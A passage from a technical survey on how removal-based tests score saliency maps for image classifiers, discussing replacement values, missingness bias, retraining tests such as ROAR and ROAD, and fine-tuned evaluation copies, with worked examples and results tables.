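Klotz and colleagues explain that occlusion fails when the covered area is smaller than the area the class occupies. In a satellite scene of farmland, the fields left uncovered are enough for the classifier, much as one wheel is enough for the either-wheel classifier. Covering part of an animal in a photograph usually affects the classifier more, because the animal's outline or head may appear only once. LIME has the same difficulty as occlusion with satellite scenes. Almost every altered copy still shows enough farmland, so LIME spreads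 the relevance nearly evenly across the patches.

Redundancy explains why confidence did not fall, but if the other fields carried the same evidence, confidence should have stayed at about 0.90 instead of rising. Either the black rectangle had an effect of its own, or it covered evidence against farmland. Klotz and colleagues attribute the unpredictable outputs to using black as the replacement value.

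A study of diseased leaves shows how comparing a saliency method with a control can be unreliable when the evidence is spread out. In *AgroVisNet*, Mandal, Ahmed and Syfullah (2026) trained a small network to recognise 12 conditions of radish, potato and pointed gourd, with 99.52% accuracy. They scored two saliency methods by replacing pixels with blurred ones in the order each method ranked them, and compared the scores with those from a random order.

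| Ranking | Images | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 200 | 0.356 | 0.932 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 200 | 0.340 | 0.925 |
| Random | 50 | 0.225 | 0.902 |

Random removal easily beat both methods on deletion. Mandal and colleagues attribute this to the leaf filling most of the frame, with symptoms spread across it, so removing a compact region can leave most of the informative texture in place. They consider insertion the better test for such images because it measures whether the marked region is sufficient for the prediction.

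The argument is reasonable, since a region can be sufficient without being necessary. But the insertion scores give only weak support to the claim that the marked regions are sufficient. The lead over the random order is at most 0.03, and the random order was run on a quarter as many images. Insertion also started from a blurred photograph, and this network remains accurate on blurred images, averaging 90.4% over five levels of blurring. If the network could already classify the starting image confidently, every order would score highly. Preferring insertion also disregards the test on which the maps did worse than chance.

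Redundancy cannot fully explain the deletion result either. If the evidence were spread evenly over the leaf, removing 10% of the pixels at random and removing a compact tenth of the leaf would each leave about 90% of the evidence, so the two curves should be similar. But random removal lowered the score much more, so it must have done some damage that compact removal did not.

The likely reason is the scattering of holes over the photograph, which may also have helped Danese and colleagues' random maps on deletion. The leaf network examines small windows of 3 × 3 and 5 × 5 pixels. If each pixel has a 10% chance of being replaced, the chance that a window survives untouched is

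$$0.9^{9} \approx 0.39 \quad \text{for } 3 \times 3, \qquad 0.9^{25} \approx 0.07 \quad \text{for } 5 \times 5$$

Removing a compact region that covers a tenth of the image leaves nearly 90% of the windows of either size intact. Removing scattered pixels therefore disrupts fine texture almost everywhere while most of the pixels remain.

Scattered replacement also mixes sharp and blurred pixels into a grain that no leaf has. The network copes badly with random noise, which is a related disturbance. When Mandal and colleagues added noise to test photographs, accuracy averaged 63.4% over five noise levels and fell to 20.2% at the strongest. The grain is weaker than this noise in smooth parts of the leaf, where a blurred pixel hardly differs from a sharp one, and Mandal and colleagues did not measure its effect separately. Some of the damage may also be a real loss of evidence, since the network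 probably recognises diseases partly by the fine texture that the replaced pixels break up.

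## What replaces a removed pixel

The blurred pixels scattered over the leaf photographs in the previous section probably did some damage beyond removing evidence. Every removal test risks something similar, because an experimenter can only change a pixel, not take it out of the image.

### Why a pixel cannot be absent

A convolutional network slides small filters over the image. At each position, a filter multiplies the pixel values beneath it by its weights $w_k$ and adds the results to a constant $b$:

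$$r = b + \sum_k w_k x_k$$

Leaving a pixel out of the filter's sum is the same as setting it to 0, which is itself a colour. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, 0 is black. Many ImageNet classifiers first rescale the values so that 0 is roughly the average colour and black is roughly −2. Either way, the filter's output is the same for a missing pixel as for a real pixel of that colour.

Removal tests therefore combine the photograph with a second image that supplies the replacement values. *Fidelity of Interpretability Methods and Perturbation Artifacts in Neural Networks* (2022) writes the result as

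$$P = X \odot M + A \odot (1 - M)$$

where $X$ is the photograph, $A$ is the second image, and $M$ is a mask with 1 for every pixel that stays and 0 for every pixel that goes. The symbol $\odot$ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. Samek and colleagues described the ideal choice of $A$ in 2015. It would remove information without adding false structure, disturbing the image's statistics or moving it far from natural images.

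### What the usual replacement values leave behind

Replacing a pixel with black removes its information only if black means nothing to the classifier. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) compares this to medical data, where a blood sugar level of 0 can't stand for a missing measurement because it would mean the patient is dead. The article also shows that integrated gradients, with black as its starting image, assigns no relevance to the black parts of a killer whale. A removal test that uses black has the same problem, because replacing black pixels with black leaves the image unchanged.

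The mean colour is a less extreme replacement, but a flat patch of it creates an edge wherever it meets the photograph. If a map traces the outline of a bird, deleting the map's top-ranked pixels leaves a grey silhouette of the bird. Insertion onto a plain background has a similar problem. Petsiuk and colleagues warn that a classifier may classify an oval region on an empty canvas as a balloon.

Petsiuk and colleagues start insertion from a blurred photograph because blur removes fine detail without adding sharp edges. They rejected blur for deletion because it keeps the coarse layout of light and colour, and a good classifier can often use that layout and the surrounding pixels to fill in a small blurred region. *Towards Fine-Grained Interpretability* (2025) uses blur for both tests, on the grounds that the altered images stay closer to natural ones.

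Random noise destroys coarse shape as well as detail, but gives the image a texture that photographs rarely have. It may also be darker or brighter than the pixels it replaces. Samek and colleagues noticed that uniform noise averages 0.5, while some pixels near the top of the image averaged more than 0.55 across their photographs, because the top of a picture often shows bright sky.

Whichever of these values replaces a pixel, its neighbours still reveal a lot about the original, so removing isolated pixels may take away little information.

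### Two pixels with two correct rankings

The replacement value matters even for a classifier with no hidden complexity. Suppose an image has two pixels with rescaled values $x = (0.1, 2)$, and the classifier computes

$$f(x) = 3x_1 + x_2$$

The output is 2.3. Setting pixel one to zero lowers it by 0.3, and setting pixel two to zero lowers it by 2, so pixel two ranks first.

Now suppose the experimenter adds random noise with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$ to one pixel at a time. The output stays the same on average, but it typically moves by $3\sigma$ for pixel one and by $\sigma$ for pixel two. Pixel one therefore ranks first by the size of this effect.

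Both rankings are correct. Relative to the average colour, pixel two contributes more to this output, but the output is more sensitive to changes in pixel one. Gradient × input gives the map (0.3, 2) and plain gradients give (3, 1), so each method scores better on one of the tests.

Changing the replacement colour alone can reverse the ranking. If the replacement value is $r$, removing pixel $i$ lowers the output by $w_i(x_i - r)$. For black, $r = -2$, so the drops are $3 \times 2.1 = 6.3$ and $1 \times 4 = 4$, and pixel one ranks first again.

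### Which methods are optimal for a linear classifier

Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Baseline*, extend this to linear classifiers with any number of pixels $d$. They define the deletion score as the sum of the outputs after each removal. If $u_j$ is the pixel removed at step $j$ and zero replaces it, the score is

$$\text{Deletion} = d\,f(x) - \sum_{j=1}^{d} (d-j+1)\, w_{u_j} x_{u_j}$$

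The first pixel's contribution is missing from all $d$ outputs, the second's from $d-1$, and so on. Removing pixels in decreasing order of $w_i x_i$ therefore gives the lowest score, which is the paper's first proposition. For a linear classifier, gradient × input, integrated gradients, occlusion and RISE all rank pixels in this order, so all four are optimal.

The second proposition concerns a test that adds uniform noise between 0 and 1 to each removed pixel. According to Picard and colleagues, the optimal methods are now plain gradients and SmoothGrad, which both rank pixels by $w_i$. The sign is wrong. This noise averages ½, so it raises the output by $w_i/2$ on average, and the expected score is

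$$\mathbb{E}[\text{Deletion}] = d\,f(x) + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{j=1}^{d} (d-j+1)\, w_{u_j}$$

To minimise the expected score, the experimenter must replace the pixels with the smallest weights first, which is the reverse of the gradient order. In the two-pixel example, starting with pixel one gives expected outputs of 3.8 and 4.3, while starting with pixel two gives 2.8 and 4.3. The proposition would hold if the experimenter subtracted the noise. If the noise averages zero, every order has the same expected score, and the weights affect only the size of the fluctuations.

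Even with the correction, a method that is optimal under one replacement need not be optimal under another, because the best order depends on $w_i x_i$ in one test and on $w_i$ alone in the other. However, the second proposition does not describe the noise test that Picard and colleagues ran on real networks, where noise replaced the pixel's value instead of being added to it. In a linear classifier, this has the same average effect, $w_i(x_i - ½)$, as painting the pixel mid-grey, which matches neither proposition.

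### Off-distribution images and missingness bias

In a neural network, the replacement can also change how the classifier treats the rest of the picture. A photograph with patches painted over is off-distribution, meaning unlike the images the classifier saw in training, and training does little to constrain the network's answers on such images. Softmax still divides all the probability among the known classes, with no option for "not enough evidence". A fall in confidence may therefore mean that the replacement removed evidence, or that the patches resemble something else.

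In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) call the resulting errors missingness bias. For a ResNet-50, they removed patches of 16 × 16 pixels from 10,000 ImageNet photographs by painting them black. When half of each image was black, the network's predictions shifted towards a few unrelated classes, including "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". It classified a photograph of a flatworm as a crossword, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, depending on which patches were black.

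Predictions also changed quickly when Jain and colleagues removed the least relevant patches first. Once a quarter of the image was gone, the new predictions were mostly unrelated in meaning to the original ones. Other replacement values and patch sizes led to similar conclusions.

One experiment tested fidelity by blackening a ResNet's input images patch by patch, starting with the top-ranked patches. It ranked the patches with four maps: the ResNet's own LIME map, one from a second ResNet with a different random start, one from a vision transformer, and a random map. The ResNet's predictions changed at about the same rate for all four, so the test could not distinguish the network's own map from a random one.

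The maps may be partly at fault, since LIME also works by painting over patches. When Jain and colleagues made LIME maps of the ResNet with eight different replacement colours, the maps agreed with each other barely more than random maps did. Retraining the ResNet on partly blackened images made its own map stand out, but retraining changed both the map and the test, so either change could explain the result.

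Missingness bias can matter in medicine. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, show a brain scan that a vision transformer correctly labels "tumour". Blackening irrelevant patches changes the answer to "healthy", although the tumour is still visible. They measure the bias by comparing how often the classifier chooses each class before and after removal:

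$$\text{bias} = \sum_c q_c \ln\frac{q_c}{p_c}$$

Here $p_c$ is the share of intact images that the classifier assigns to class $c$, and $q_c$ is the share after random removal. If a classifier calls 50% of the intact scans healthy and 80% of the altered ones, the bias is 0.19. If the shares don't change, the bias is 0.

This measure can miss errors that cancel out, such as equal numbers of tumours labelled healthy and healthy brains labelled as tumours. It can also count correct behaviour as bias, because a classifier should label more images "healthy" if the black patches hide the tumours. Sridhar and colleagues partly addressed the second problem by leaving the central patches uncovered, since tumours are most likely there, and still found the shift towards "healthy".

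People can't reliably predict how a classifier will respond to an altered image from how strange it looks to them. In *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024) compared two ResNet-50s that had been trained differently. When flat colour covered much of a photograph, one network's confidence dropped quickly, while the other still recognised the object with high confidence. They attribute the difference to the second network's training on heavily altered images, which taught it to ignore uninformative patches.

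Filling the gaps with pieces of other training photographs made the classifier's confidence fall steeply. Each piece was natural on its own but added evidence for other classes. In these experiments, when regions were removed at random, the choice of replacement affected the confidence curve more than the regions' size or shape or the choice of network did.

### Dropping patches from a vision transformer

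Vision transformers offer a way to remove part of an image without replacing it. The network turns each patch of the image into a list of numbers, called a token, that also encodes the patch's position. Each token then collects information from the others through a weighted average. The weight that token $i$ gives to token $j$ is

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{k \in S} e^{s_{ik}}}$$

where $s_{ij}$ is a learned measure of how relevant $j$ is to $i$, and $S$ is the set of tokens present. The formula works for a set of any size. If the experimenter deletes a token, the sum has one term fewer and the remaining weights still add up to 1. A convolutional filter has no such flexibility, because it expects a value at every position.

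Jain and colleagues dropped tokens from a small vision transformer and repeated their tests. Its predictions stayed spread evenly over the classes, and it often kept its original answer even with large parts of the image missing. When the answer did change, the new class was usually related to the old one. The fidelity test also worked better. Removing patches in the order of the transformer's own LIME map changed its predictions fastest, followed by the order of a second transformer's map. Following the ResNet's map or the random map had little effect.

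Dropping tokens still biases some transformers. If a network was trained only on complete images, a partial set of tokens may also be unlike its training data. On one of three collections of medical images, Sridhar and colleagues measured a bias of 0.170 with black patches and 0.150 when the transformer ignored the removed patches. Replacing them with the mean colour gave 0.097, and a simple correction to the class scores gave 0.009.

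Removing whole patches also limits how finely a map can be tested. A 224 × 224 photograph cut into 16 × 16-pixel patches has only 196 removable parts, so the test cannot check how the map ranks pixels within a patch.

### Rankings under eleven replacement values

Picard and colleagues tested how much the replacement value matters by repeating the deletion test with 11 replacements, including single colours, random noise, shuffled pixels, and versions of the original photograph with scrambled spatial frequencies. They scored over 15 saliency methods for a ResNet50 on more than 2,000 ImageNet photographs.

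The deletion ranking of the methods changed greatly depending on what replaced the removed pixels. Wickstrøm and colleagues had reordered methods by varying several settings together, but here changing the replacement alone was enough to reorder them. Deletion rankings were equally unstable for a vision transformer.

Insertion rankings were much steadier across the same 11 replacements, in an experiment with 14,000 explanations. Picard and colleagues argue that this steadiness is misleading. To measure how far an altered image $x$ is off-distribution, they compared the network's internal features for it, $h(x)$, with those for the nearest training image $t$:

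$$\text{distance}(x) = \min_{t}\,\lVert h(x) - h(t) \rVert$$

On average, 80% of the insertion score came from steps where this distance was large, whereas most of the deletion score came from images that still resembled the training data. This is because insertion starts with an emptied image and deletion with an intact one. Picard and colleagues conclude that insertion mainly rewards maps that quickly make the image resemble the training data again, whatever the replacement value.

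The 80% figure shows where the score accumulates, which need not be where the ranking is decided. A step at which every map gives a confidence of 0.9 adds a lot to each score without changing the differences between them. The figure is still a good reason not to assume that a stable insertion ranking is correct. Across nine replacements and 6,000 explanations, insertion rankings varied somewhat more for the vision transformer, so the stability may also depend on the network.

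### Removing information while staying natural

A good replacement should remove information and keep the image close to the training data. Picard and colleagues measured the first by how far the class scores fell and the second by the distance to the nearest training image. Among the usual replacements, those that removed more information also moved the image further from the training data.

Picard and colleagues fed a ResNet50 images in which every pixel had been replaced, and for most kinds of replacement it predicted a class with high confidence. The end of a deletion curve and the start of an insertion curve may therefore reflect the network's response to grey or noise.

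Generative models can fill the gaps with realistic content, but that content may restore the evidence that was removed. Picard and colleagues give the example of a classifier that recognises a husky by the snow behind it. A faithful map ranks the snow first, so the test removes it, but the generative model fills the gap with more snow. The classifier's confidence stays high, so the faithful map gets a bad score.

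Blücher and colleagues instead call a replacement reliable if the classifier still recognises the original class after random pixel removal. A generative model did best by this standard. But the standard is ambiguous, because high confidence can also mean that the replacement has failed to remove the evidence, as in the husky example.

Picard and colleagues propose a replacement that depends on the network but not on the photograph. The last layer of a classifier computes the class scores from a list of features as $z = Wh + b$. If all the features are zero, only the constants $b$ remain, and the image has contributed nothing. They search for an image that produces this result:

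$$\varphi^* = \arg\min_{\varphi} \bigl\lVert h\bigl(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(r e^{i\varphi})\bigr) \bigr\rVert^2, \qquad x^* = \mathcal{F}^{-1}\bigl(r e^{i\varphi^*}\bigr)$$

An image can be described as a sum of wave patterns. The search fixes the strength $r$ of each pattern at its average over the data set, which keeps some of the statistics of natural photographs, and adjusts only the positions of the waves, $\varphi$. The operation $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ then turns the patterns back into an image. This image removed information more efficiently than the usual replacements and stayed closer to the training data.

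Some of this success follows from how the replacement image is defined. Setting its features to zero removes its contribution to the class scores and also limits its distance to the training data, because the nearest training image is then the one with the weakest features. Picard and colleagues acknowledge that the search may not find the best possible image. A patch of the image also may not be neutral when surrounded by the rest of a photograph. And because each network needs its own replacement, comparing two networks also means comparing two different tests. Their measurements show a better trade-off, but they do not show that the new replacement identifies the more faithful map.

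### Combining both removal orders

Another approach looks for a score that depends less on the replacement. Blücher and colleagues ranked six saliency methods and a random control map on 100 ImageNet photographs in 40 test setups, which combined five replacements, four region counts and two networks. Removing the most relevant regions first (MoRF) produced 17 different rankings, and removing the least relevant first (LeRF) produced 23.

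The two removal orders, most relevant first (MoRF) and least relevant first (LeRF), could give opposite results for the same method. One comparison tested integrated gradients, relevance propagation and plain gradients. When pieces of other photographs replaced the removed pixels, integrated gradients ranked first in MoRF and last in LeRF. Its positions were reversed when a generative model filled the gaps.

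Part of the explanation lies in the random control. Let $R$ be the area under the confidence curve when regions disappear in random order, and let MoRF and LeRF stand for the areas under the other two curves. Blücher and colleagues measure a map's improvement over random removal in each order and add the results:

$$\text{SRG} = (R - \text{MoRF}) + (\text{LeRF} - R) = \text{LeRF} - \text{MoRF}$$

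They call this the symmetric relevance gain. It is essentially the area between the perturbation curves that Samek and colleagues had proposed in 2015. The first bracket can never exceed $R$ and the second can never exceed $1 - R$. A replacement that makes confidence collapse after any removal therefore leaves little room for improvement in MoRF and plenty in LeRF. Two invented cases show how the sum can compensate:

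| Replacement | MoRF | Random | LeRF | Gain in MoRF | Gain in LeRF | SRG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.40 |
| Harsh | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.40 |

Across the 40 setups, the symmetric relevance gain produced only seven different rankings, which differed in the order of neighbouring, low-ranked methods. Its scores also varied less. For relevance propagation, the variance was 0.0005, compared with 0.0110 for the gain in MoRF and 0.0128 in LeRF.

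However, the replacement value still affects both of the remaining curves after $R$ cancels. For the two-pixel classifier, the symmetric relevance gain favours the map that ranks pixel two first when the replacement is the average colour, but the map that ranks pixel one first when the replacement is black.

Picard and colleagues found the same weakness in a real network, a ResNet50. They computed the gain for 12 methods with 10 replacements, and the ranking still changed with the replacement. They suggest that Blücher and colleagues had not tried replacements that remove enough information. That is unlikely to be the only reason the results differ, since using pieces of other photographs as replacements had made confidence fall steeply. A ranking of 12 methods can also change in more ways than a ranking of six, and Blücher and colleagues averaged each map over regions before ranking the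 methods, which may have evened out some differences. The symmetric relevance gain is a sounder default than either removal order alone, but a ranking based on it still needs checking with several replacement values.

Some methods replace pixels to make their maps, and they can score better when the test uses the same replacement values. Blücher and colleagues measured this effect for maps of Shapley values, using a test that filled each gap from the surrounding pixels. Maps made with the same filling had a symmetric relevance gain of 0.47, while maps made with the mean colour had 0.40. Relevance propagation, which needs no replacement, had 0.35, so in this test the Shapley maps made with a different filling still ranked above it, but by a smaller margin.

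## Separating lost evidence from damage to the image

As the previous section showed, a removal test damages an image as well as taking evidence out of it. A fall in confidence therefore combines two effects:

$$\text{drop in confidence} = \text{effect of lost evidence} + \text{effect of damage}$$

The second term covers any effect of making the image unlike the training images. The sum is a simplification because the two effects can interact. However, a removal test measures only the total.

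Damage to the image distorts a comparison between maps when some maps cause more of it than others, which can happen because the areas they mark for removal differ in shape. Suppose removing the scattered top pixels of one map lowers confidence by 0.50, while removing the compact region marked by another lowers it by 0.40. If damage accounts for 0.35 of the first drop and 0.05 of the second, lost evidence accounts for the remaining 0.15 and 0.35. The compact map then gets the worse score even though it marks more than twice as much evidence.

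In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the mean colour. The accuracy of a ResNet-50 trained on the original photographs fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. New ResNet-50s trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%, so most of the information needed to name the class had survived.

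Part of the 63-point gap may come from lost evidence rather than damage to the image. As with the leaf photographs, random removal may have destroyed fine texture that the original network used, and the new networks may have learned to use colour or coarse shape instead.

### Removing pixels and retraining

Hooker and colleagues turned this comparison into the Remove and Retrain (ROAR) test:

1. Make a saliency map of every training and test image for the original classifier.
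2. Replace the most relevant 10% of the pixels in each image with the mean colour.
3. Train a new network of the same design, from random starting weights, on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
5. Train four more networks in the same way and average the five accuracies.
6. Repeat with 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the pixels removed.

Low accuracy is a good result for the saliency map, because it means the new networks could not make up for the missing pixels. These networks were trained on images with similar grey holes, so unfamiliarity with the holes does not explain the low accuracy.

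The table shows some of the ImageNet results, as accuracy in per cent. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, like SmoothGrad, use gradients for noisy copies of an image, here 15 copies. SmoothGrad-Squared averages the squares of these gradients, and VarGrad takes their variance. The Sobel filter is an edge detector.

| Ranking | 10% removed | 50% removed | 90% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 72.65 | 69.13 | 63.53 |
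| Sobel filter | 72.89 | 71.61 | 65.94 |
| Plain gradients | 72.94 | 70.97 | 66.75 |
| Integrated gradients | 73.17 | 72.03 | 68.20 |
| Guided backpropagation | 72.29 | 71.18 | 70.38 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 69.35 | 41.55 | 11.09 |
| VarGrad | 69.24 | 39.23 | 10.41 |

When the classifier was retrained on images with half their pixels removed, plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation all did worse than a random ranking. Ordinary SmoothGrad did no better. Without retraining, the three basic methods seemed to work, because accuracy fell quickly when the pixels they ranked highest were removed.

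VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared did far better than random, but the shape of the removed area may explain part of their lead. Hooker and colleagues noticed that these two methods tended to remove whole objects, while the others removed pixels spread more widely over the image. A new network can learn to fill in isolated pixels from their neighbours.

Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, tested the effect of shape with two controls that ignore the classifier. One removes random pixels, the other a single random rectangle of the same total area. On photographs of 200 bird species, new networks reached 62% accuracy when 90% of the image was removed as scattered pixels, but only 5.3% when it was removed as a rectangle. A map that marks compact regions can therefore beat the random-pixel control because of its shape alone.

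Song and colleagues also blurred existing maps before running ROAR. Blurring uses neither the classifier nor the image, so it cannot add information about the classifier to a map. Yet blurring improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons across three image collections. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* had reported the same effect for one method in 2021.

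The blurring result is weaker evidence against ROAR than the random-rectangle result. Blurring adds no information about the classifier, but it may still make a noisy map more accurate, just as the average of several faulty thermometers is usually closer to the true temperature than a single reading. This cannot explain the random-rectangle result, because a random rectangle does not depend on the classifier and so cannot be accurate about it.

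### What retraining measures

ROAR tests different networks from the one that the maps explain. Hooker and colleagues defend the test by arguing that if accuracy falls, the removed pixels were very probably informative to the original network. If accuracy holds, either the original network had no use for those pixels or other pixels carry the same information. They expect such redundancy to produce a sharp fall in accuracy once the last copy of the information is removed, so they test several levels of removal.

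Another possibility is that the original network used the pixels but a new network can manage without them. *Feature Perturbation Augmentation for Reliable Evaluation of Importance Estimators in Neural Networks*, by Brocki and Chung, suggests that this is why ROAR rates gradients below chance. They argue that measuring how much information is left for a new network differs from measuring how much the original network has lost. *GANMEX* (2020) likewise treats ROAR as a test of whether a method finds the key features of a data set.

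A small example shows how the two can come apart. Let the class depend on whether a number $z$ is positive, let $\eta$ be unrelated noise, and let an input have three features:

$$x_1 = 2z + \eta, \qquad x_2 = z + \eta, \qquad x_3 = \eta$$

A classifier that computes $x_1 - x_3 = 2z$ is always right. Feature $x_3$ carries no information about the class on its own, but this classifier uses it to cancel the noise. If $z$ and $\eta$ follow standard normal distributions, replacing $x_3$ with its mean of 0 lowers the classifier's accuracy to 85%. A classifier retrained without $x_3$ can compute $x_1 - x_2 = z$ and is again always right. ROAR would therefore penalise a map for ranking $x_3$ highly, even though the original classifier depends on it.

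The artificial data that Hooker and colleagues used to check ROAR have the same structure. Only four of the 16 features carry information about the class, but all 16 share a noise term. For a worst-case ranking, they put the 12 uninformative features first. When they removed features in this order, accuracy fell quickly without retraining but held until all 12 were gone with retraining. They take this difference as evidence that retraining is necessary. But a least-squares classifier like theirs generally gives weight to the uninformative features to cancel the shared noise, so the ranking, though wrong about which features carry information, was only partly wrong about which ones the classifier used.

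ROAR scores a method as a whole rather than a single map, and it requires a lot of computation. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) compared eight methods at five levels of removal with three repeats, which takes 120 training runs. That was feasible for the small images of CIFAR-10 but not for ImageNet. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) kept to CIFAR-10 for the same reason.

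### When the shape of the hole reveals the class

Retraining can introduce new evidence. *Robust Explainability* (2021) warns that a retrained network may learn from the sharp edges around replaced pixels, and *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) points out that the positions of the missing pixels are themselves a clue.

*A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) gives an example. Suppose the task is to decide whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A faithful map marks the object, so the test puts a grey hole where the object was. A retrained network can classify the image by the position of the hole. Accuracy stays high, so the faithful map gets a bad score.

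They describe the problem with mutual information, written $I$, which measures in bits how much one quantity reveals about another. Let $C$ be the class, $M$ the mask that records which pixels are missing, and $x'$ the altered image. Then

$$I(x'; C) = I(C; x' \mid M) + I(C; M) - I(C; M \mid x')$$

The left side is what a retrained network can learn about the class. It should depend only on $I(C; x' \mid M)$, the information the altered image adds about the class once the mask is known. But the mask also contributes $I(C; M)$, minus $I(C; M \mid x')$, the information it would still add once the altered image is known.

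In the left-or-right example, the mask reveals the class completely, which is worth 1 bit, and the remaining pixels reveal nothing. If the hole is visible, knowing the mask adds nothing to what the image already shows, so the total is $0 + 1 - 0 = 1$ bit and a retrained network can classify every image correctly. If the filling hides the hole completely, the total is $0 + 1 - 1 = 0$ bits and the network can only guess.

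Rong and colleagues tested how much information real masks contain by training a ResNet-18 on the masks without any pixel values from the photographs. On CIFAR-10, it reached almost 80% accuracy with masks from one saliency method, compared with about 85% for a network trained on the full images. Another small network identified almost perfectly which pixels had been replaced with the mean colour.

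Their remedy is to fill the holes less visibly. They set each missing pixel to a weighted average of its eight neighbours:

$$x_{i,j} = \tfrac{1}{6}\sum_{\text{direct}} x + \tfrac{1}{12}\sum_{\text{diagonal}} x$$

The direct neighbours are the pixels above, below, left and right. When two neighbouring pixels are missing, each appears in the other's equation, so a program solves all the equations together. It then adds a little random noise, because a network could otherwise learn to recognise perfectly smooth patches.

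Rong and colleagues used this filling to rank eight saliency methods and compared the rankings from different versions of the test. The table shows the rank correlations.

| Rankings compared | CIFAR-10, mean colour | CIFAR-10, interpolation | Food-101, mean colour | Food-101, interpolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoRF and LeRF, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 | −0.26 | 0.26 |
| MoRF and LeRF, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 | 0.32 | −0.03 |
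| With and without retraining, MoRF | 0.15 | 0.84 | 0.12 | 0.81 |
| With and without retraining, LeRF | 0.09 | 0.94 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

With interpolation, retraining hardly changed the ranking on either collection. Rong and colleagues therefore recommend skipping retraining, and call the resulting test Remove and Debias (ROAD). Scoring one method on CIFAR-10 took 33 seconds, compared with 3,903 for ROAR. ROAD also tests the original classifier, which removes the main objection to ROAR.

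The gain in consistency between the two removal orders is less certain. On Food-101, a dataset of larger photographs of dishes, the MoRF and LeRF rankings showed no agreement after interpolation without retraining. Rong and colleagues attribute this to the small differences between methods on this dataset, which make the rankings noisy. They add that perfect agreement may not be desirable, since a method can be better at finding irrelevant pixels than relevant ones.

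Interpolation also restores some of the evidence the test is meant to remove. On CIFAR-10, the correlation between directly neighbouring pixels is 0.89, so an isolated pixel is easy to reconstruct. If a map's top pixels are scattered, removing them therefore takes away little evidence, however well the map ranks them. This may be why Song and colleagues found that blurring a map improved its ROAD score in 78 of 81 comparisons, slightly more often than it improved the ROAR score.

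### Training with random masks

Another approach is to train the classifier on images with missing pixels, so that masked images resemble its training data. In *Feature Perturbation Augmentation*, Brocki and Chung use this approach and train the network only once. They blacken random pixels in half of the training batches and enlarge some of them into small squares. The masks do not depend on any saliency method, so their shapes cannot favour one method over another or reveal the class.

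The extra training lowered accuracy from 76.2% to 74.7% on ImageNet and from 83.5% to 81.5% on Food-101, but only from 93.0% to 92.7% on CIFAR-10.

Training with masks also changed how the saliency methods compared. Brocki and Chung scored them by the area between the LeRF and MoRF curves. A larger area is better, and a random ranking gets 0. The table gives four of their results on Food-101.

| Method | Ordinary training | Training with random masks |
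|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, signs kept | 11.6 | 67.7 |
| Integrated gradients, signs ignored | 22.6 | 29.4 |
| SmoothGrad × input, signs kept | 30.3 | 69.4 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 31.2 | 31.3 |

Integrated gradients with signs rose from eighth to second of the nine methods. With signed scores, Brocki and Chung found an early rise in LeRF curves only on the network trained with masks. They conclude that the signs were meaningful on the ordinary network too, but that damage to the image had hidden the effect of removing evidence against the class.

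However, they also made new maps for the new network, so both the maps and the test changed, as in Jain and colleagues' retraining experiment. The higher scores may mean that the test became more accurate, or that training with masks produced a network whose gradients better reflect what it uses.

The test evaluates maps of the new network. That hardly matters to someone about to deploy that network, but someone who wants to check maps of an existing network gets a result about a different one. Brocki and Chung also caution that random masks protect only against random damage. The pixels removed using a saliency map are selected for their effect on the network, so removing them may act more like a deliberate attack.

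### Fine-tuning a copy of the classifier

In *F-Fidelity*, Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024) copy the original network, train the copy a little further on randomly masked images, and use it only for the test. The original network and its maps stay unchanged. All saliency methods share one copy, so testing more methods requires no extra training.

The test also limits how much it removes. Let $k$ be the number of top-ranked pixels under examination, $d$ the number of pixels in the image, and $\beta$ the largest share that fine-tuning removed. Instead of removing all $k$ pixels, the test removes a random selection of them, whose size is

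$$\min(\alpha k,\; \beta d)$$

where $\alpha$ is a chosen fraction. It repeats the random removal several times and records how often the copy's answer becomes wrong. A matching test removes pixels from outside the top $k$, where a faithful map should cause few errors.

To test F-Fidelity, Zheng and colleagues mixed random noise into maps from SmoothGrad-Squared or Grad-CAM, in proportions of 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100%. Maps with less noise should rank higher, so the correct order of the six versions is known in advance. They compared F-Fidelity with ordinary removal, ROAR, and R-Fidelity, which uses the same partial removal as F-Fidelity but no fine-tuning.

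All four tests recovered the correct order overall when they removed low-ranked pixels, but their results differed when they removed high-ranked pixels from images classified by a ResNet. In the table, 1 means the correct order and −1 means the exact reverse (the paper uses the opposite sign).

| Images and original maps | Ordinary removal | ROAR | R-Fidelity | F-Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, SmoothGrad-Squared | 0.68 | 0.66 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
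| CIFAR-100, Grad-CAM | −0.81 | −0.99 | −0.20 | 0.60 |
| Tiny ImageNet, SmoothGrad-Squared | 0.69 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Tiny ImageNet, Grad-CAM | 0.97 | −0.63 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

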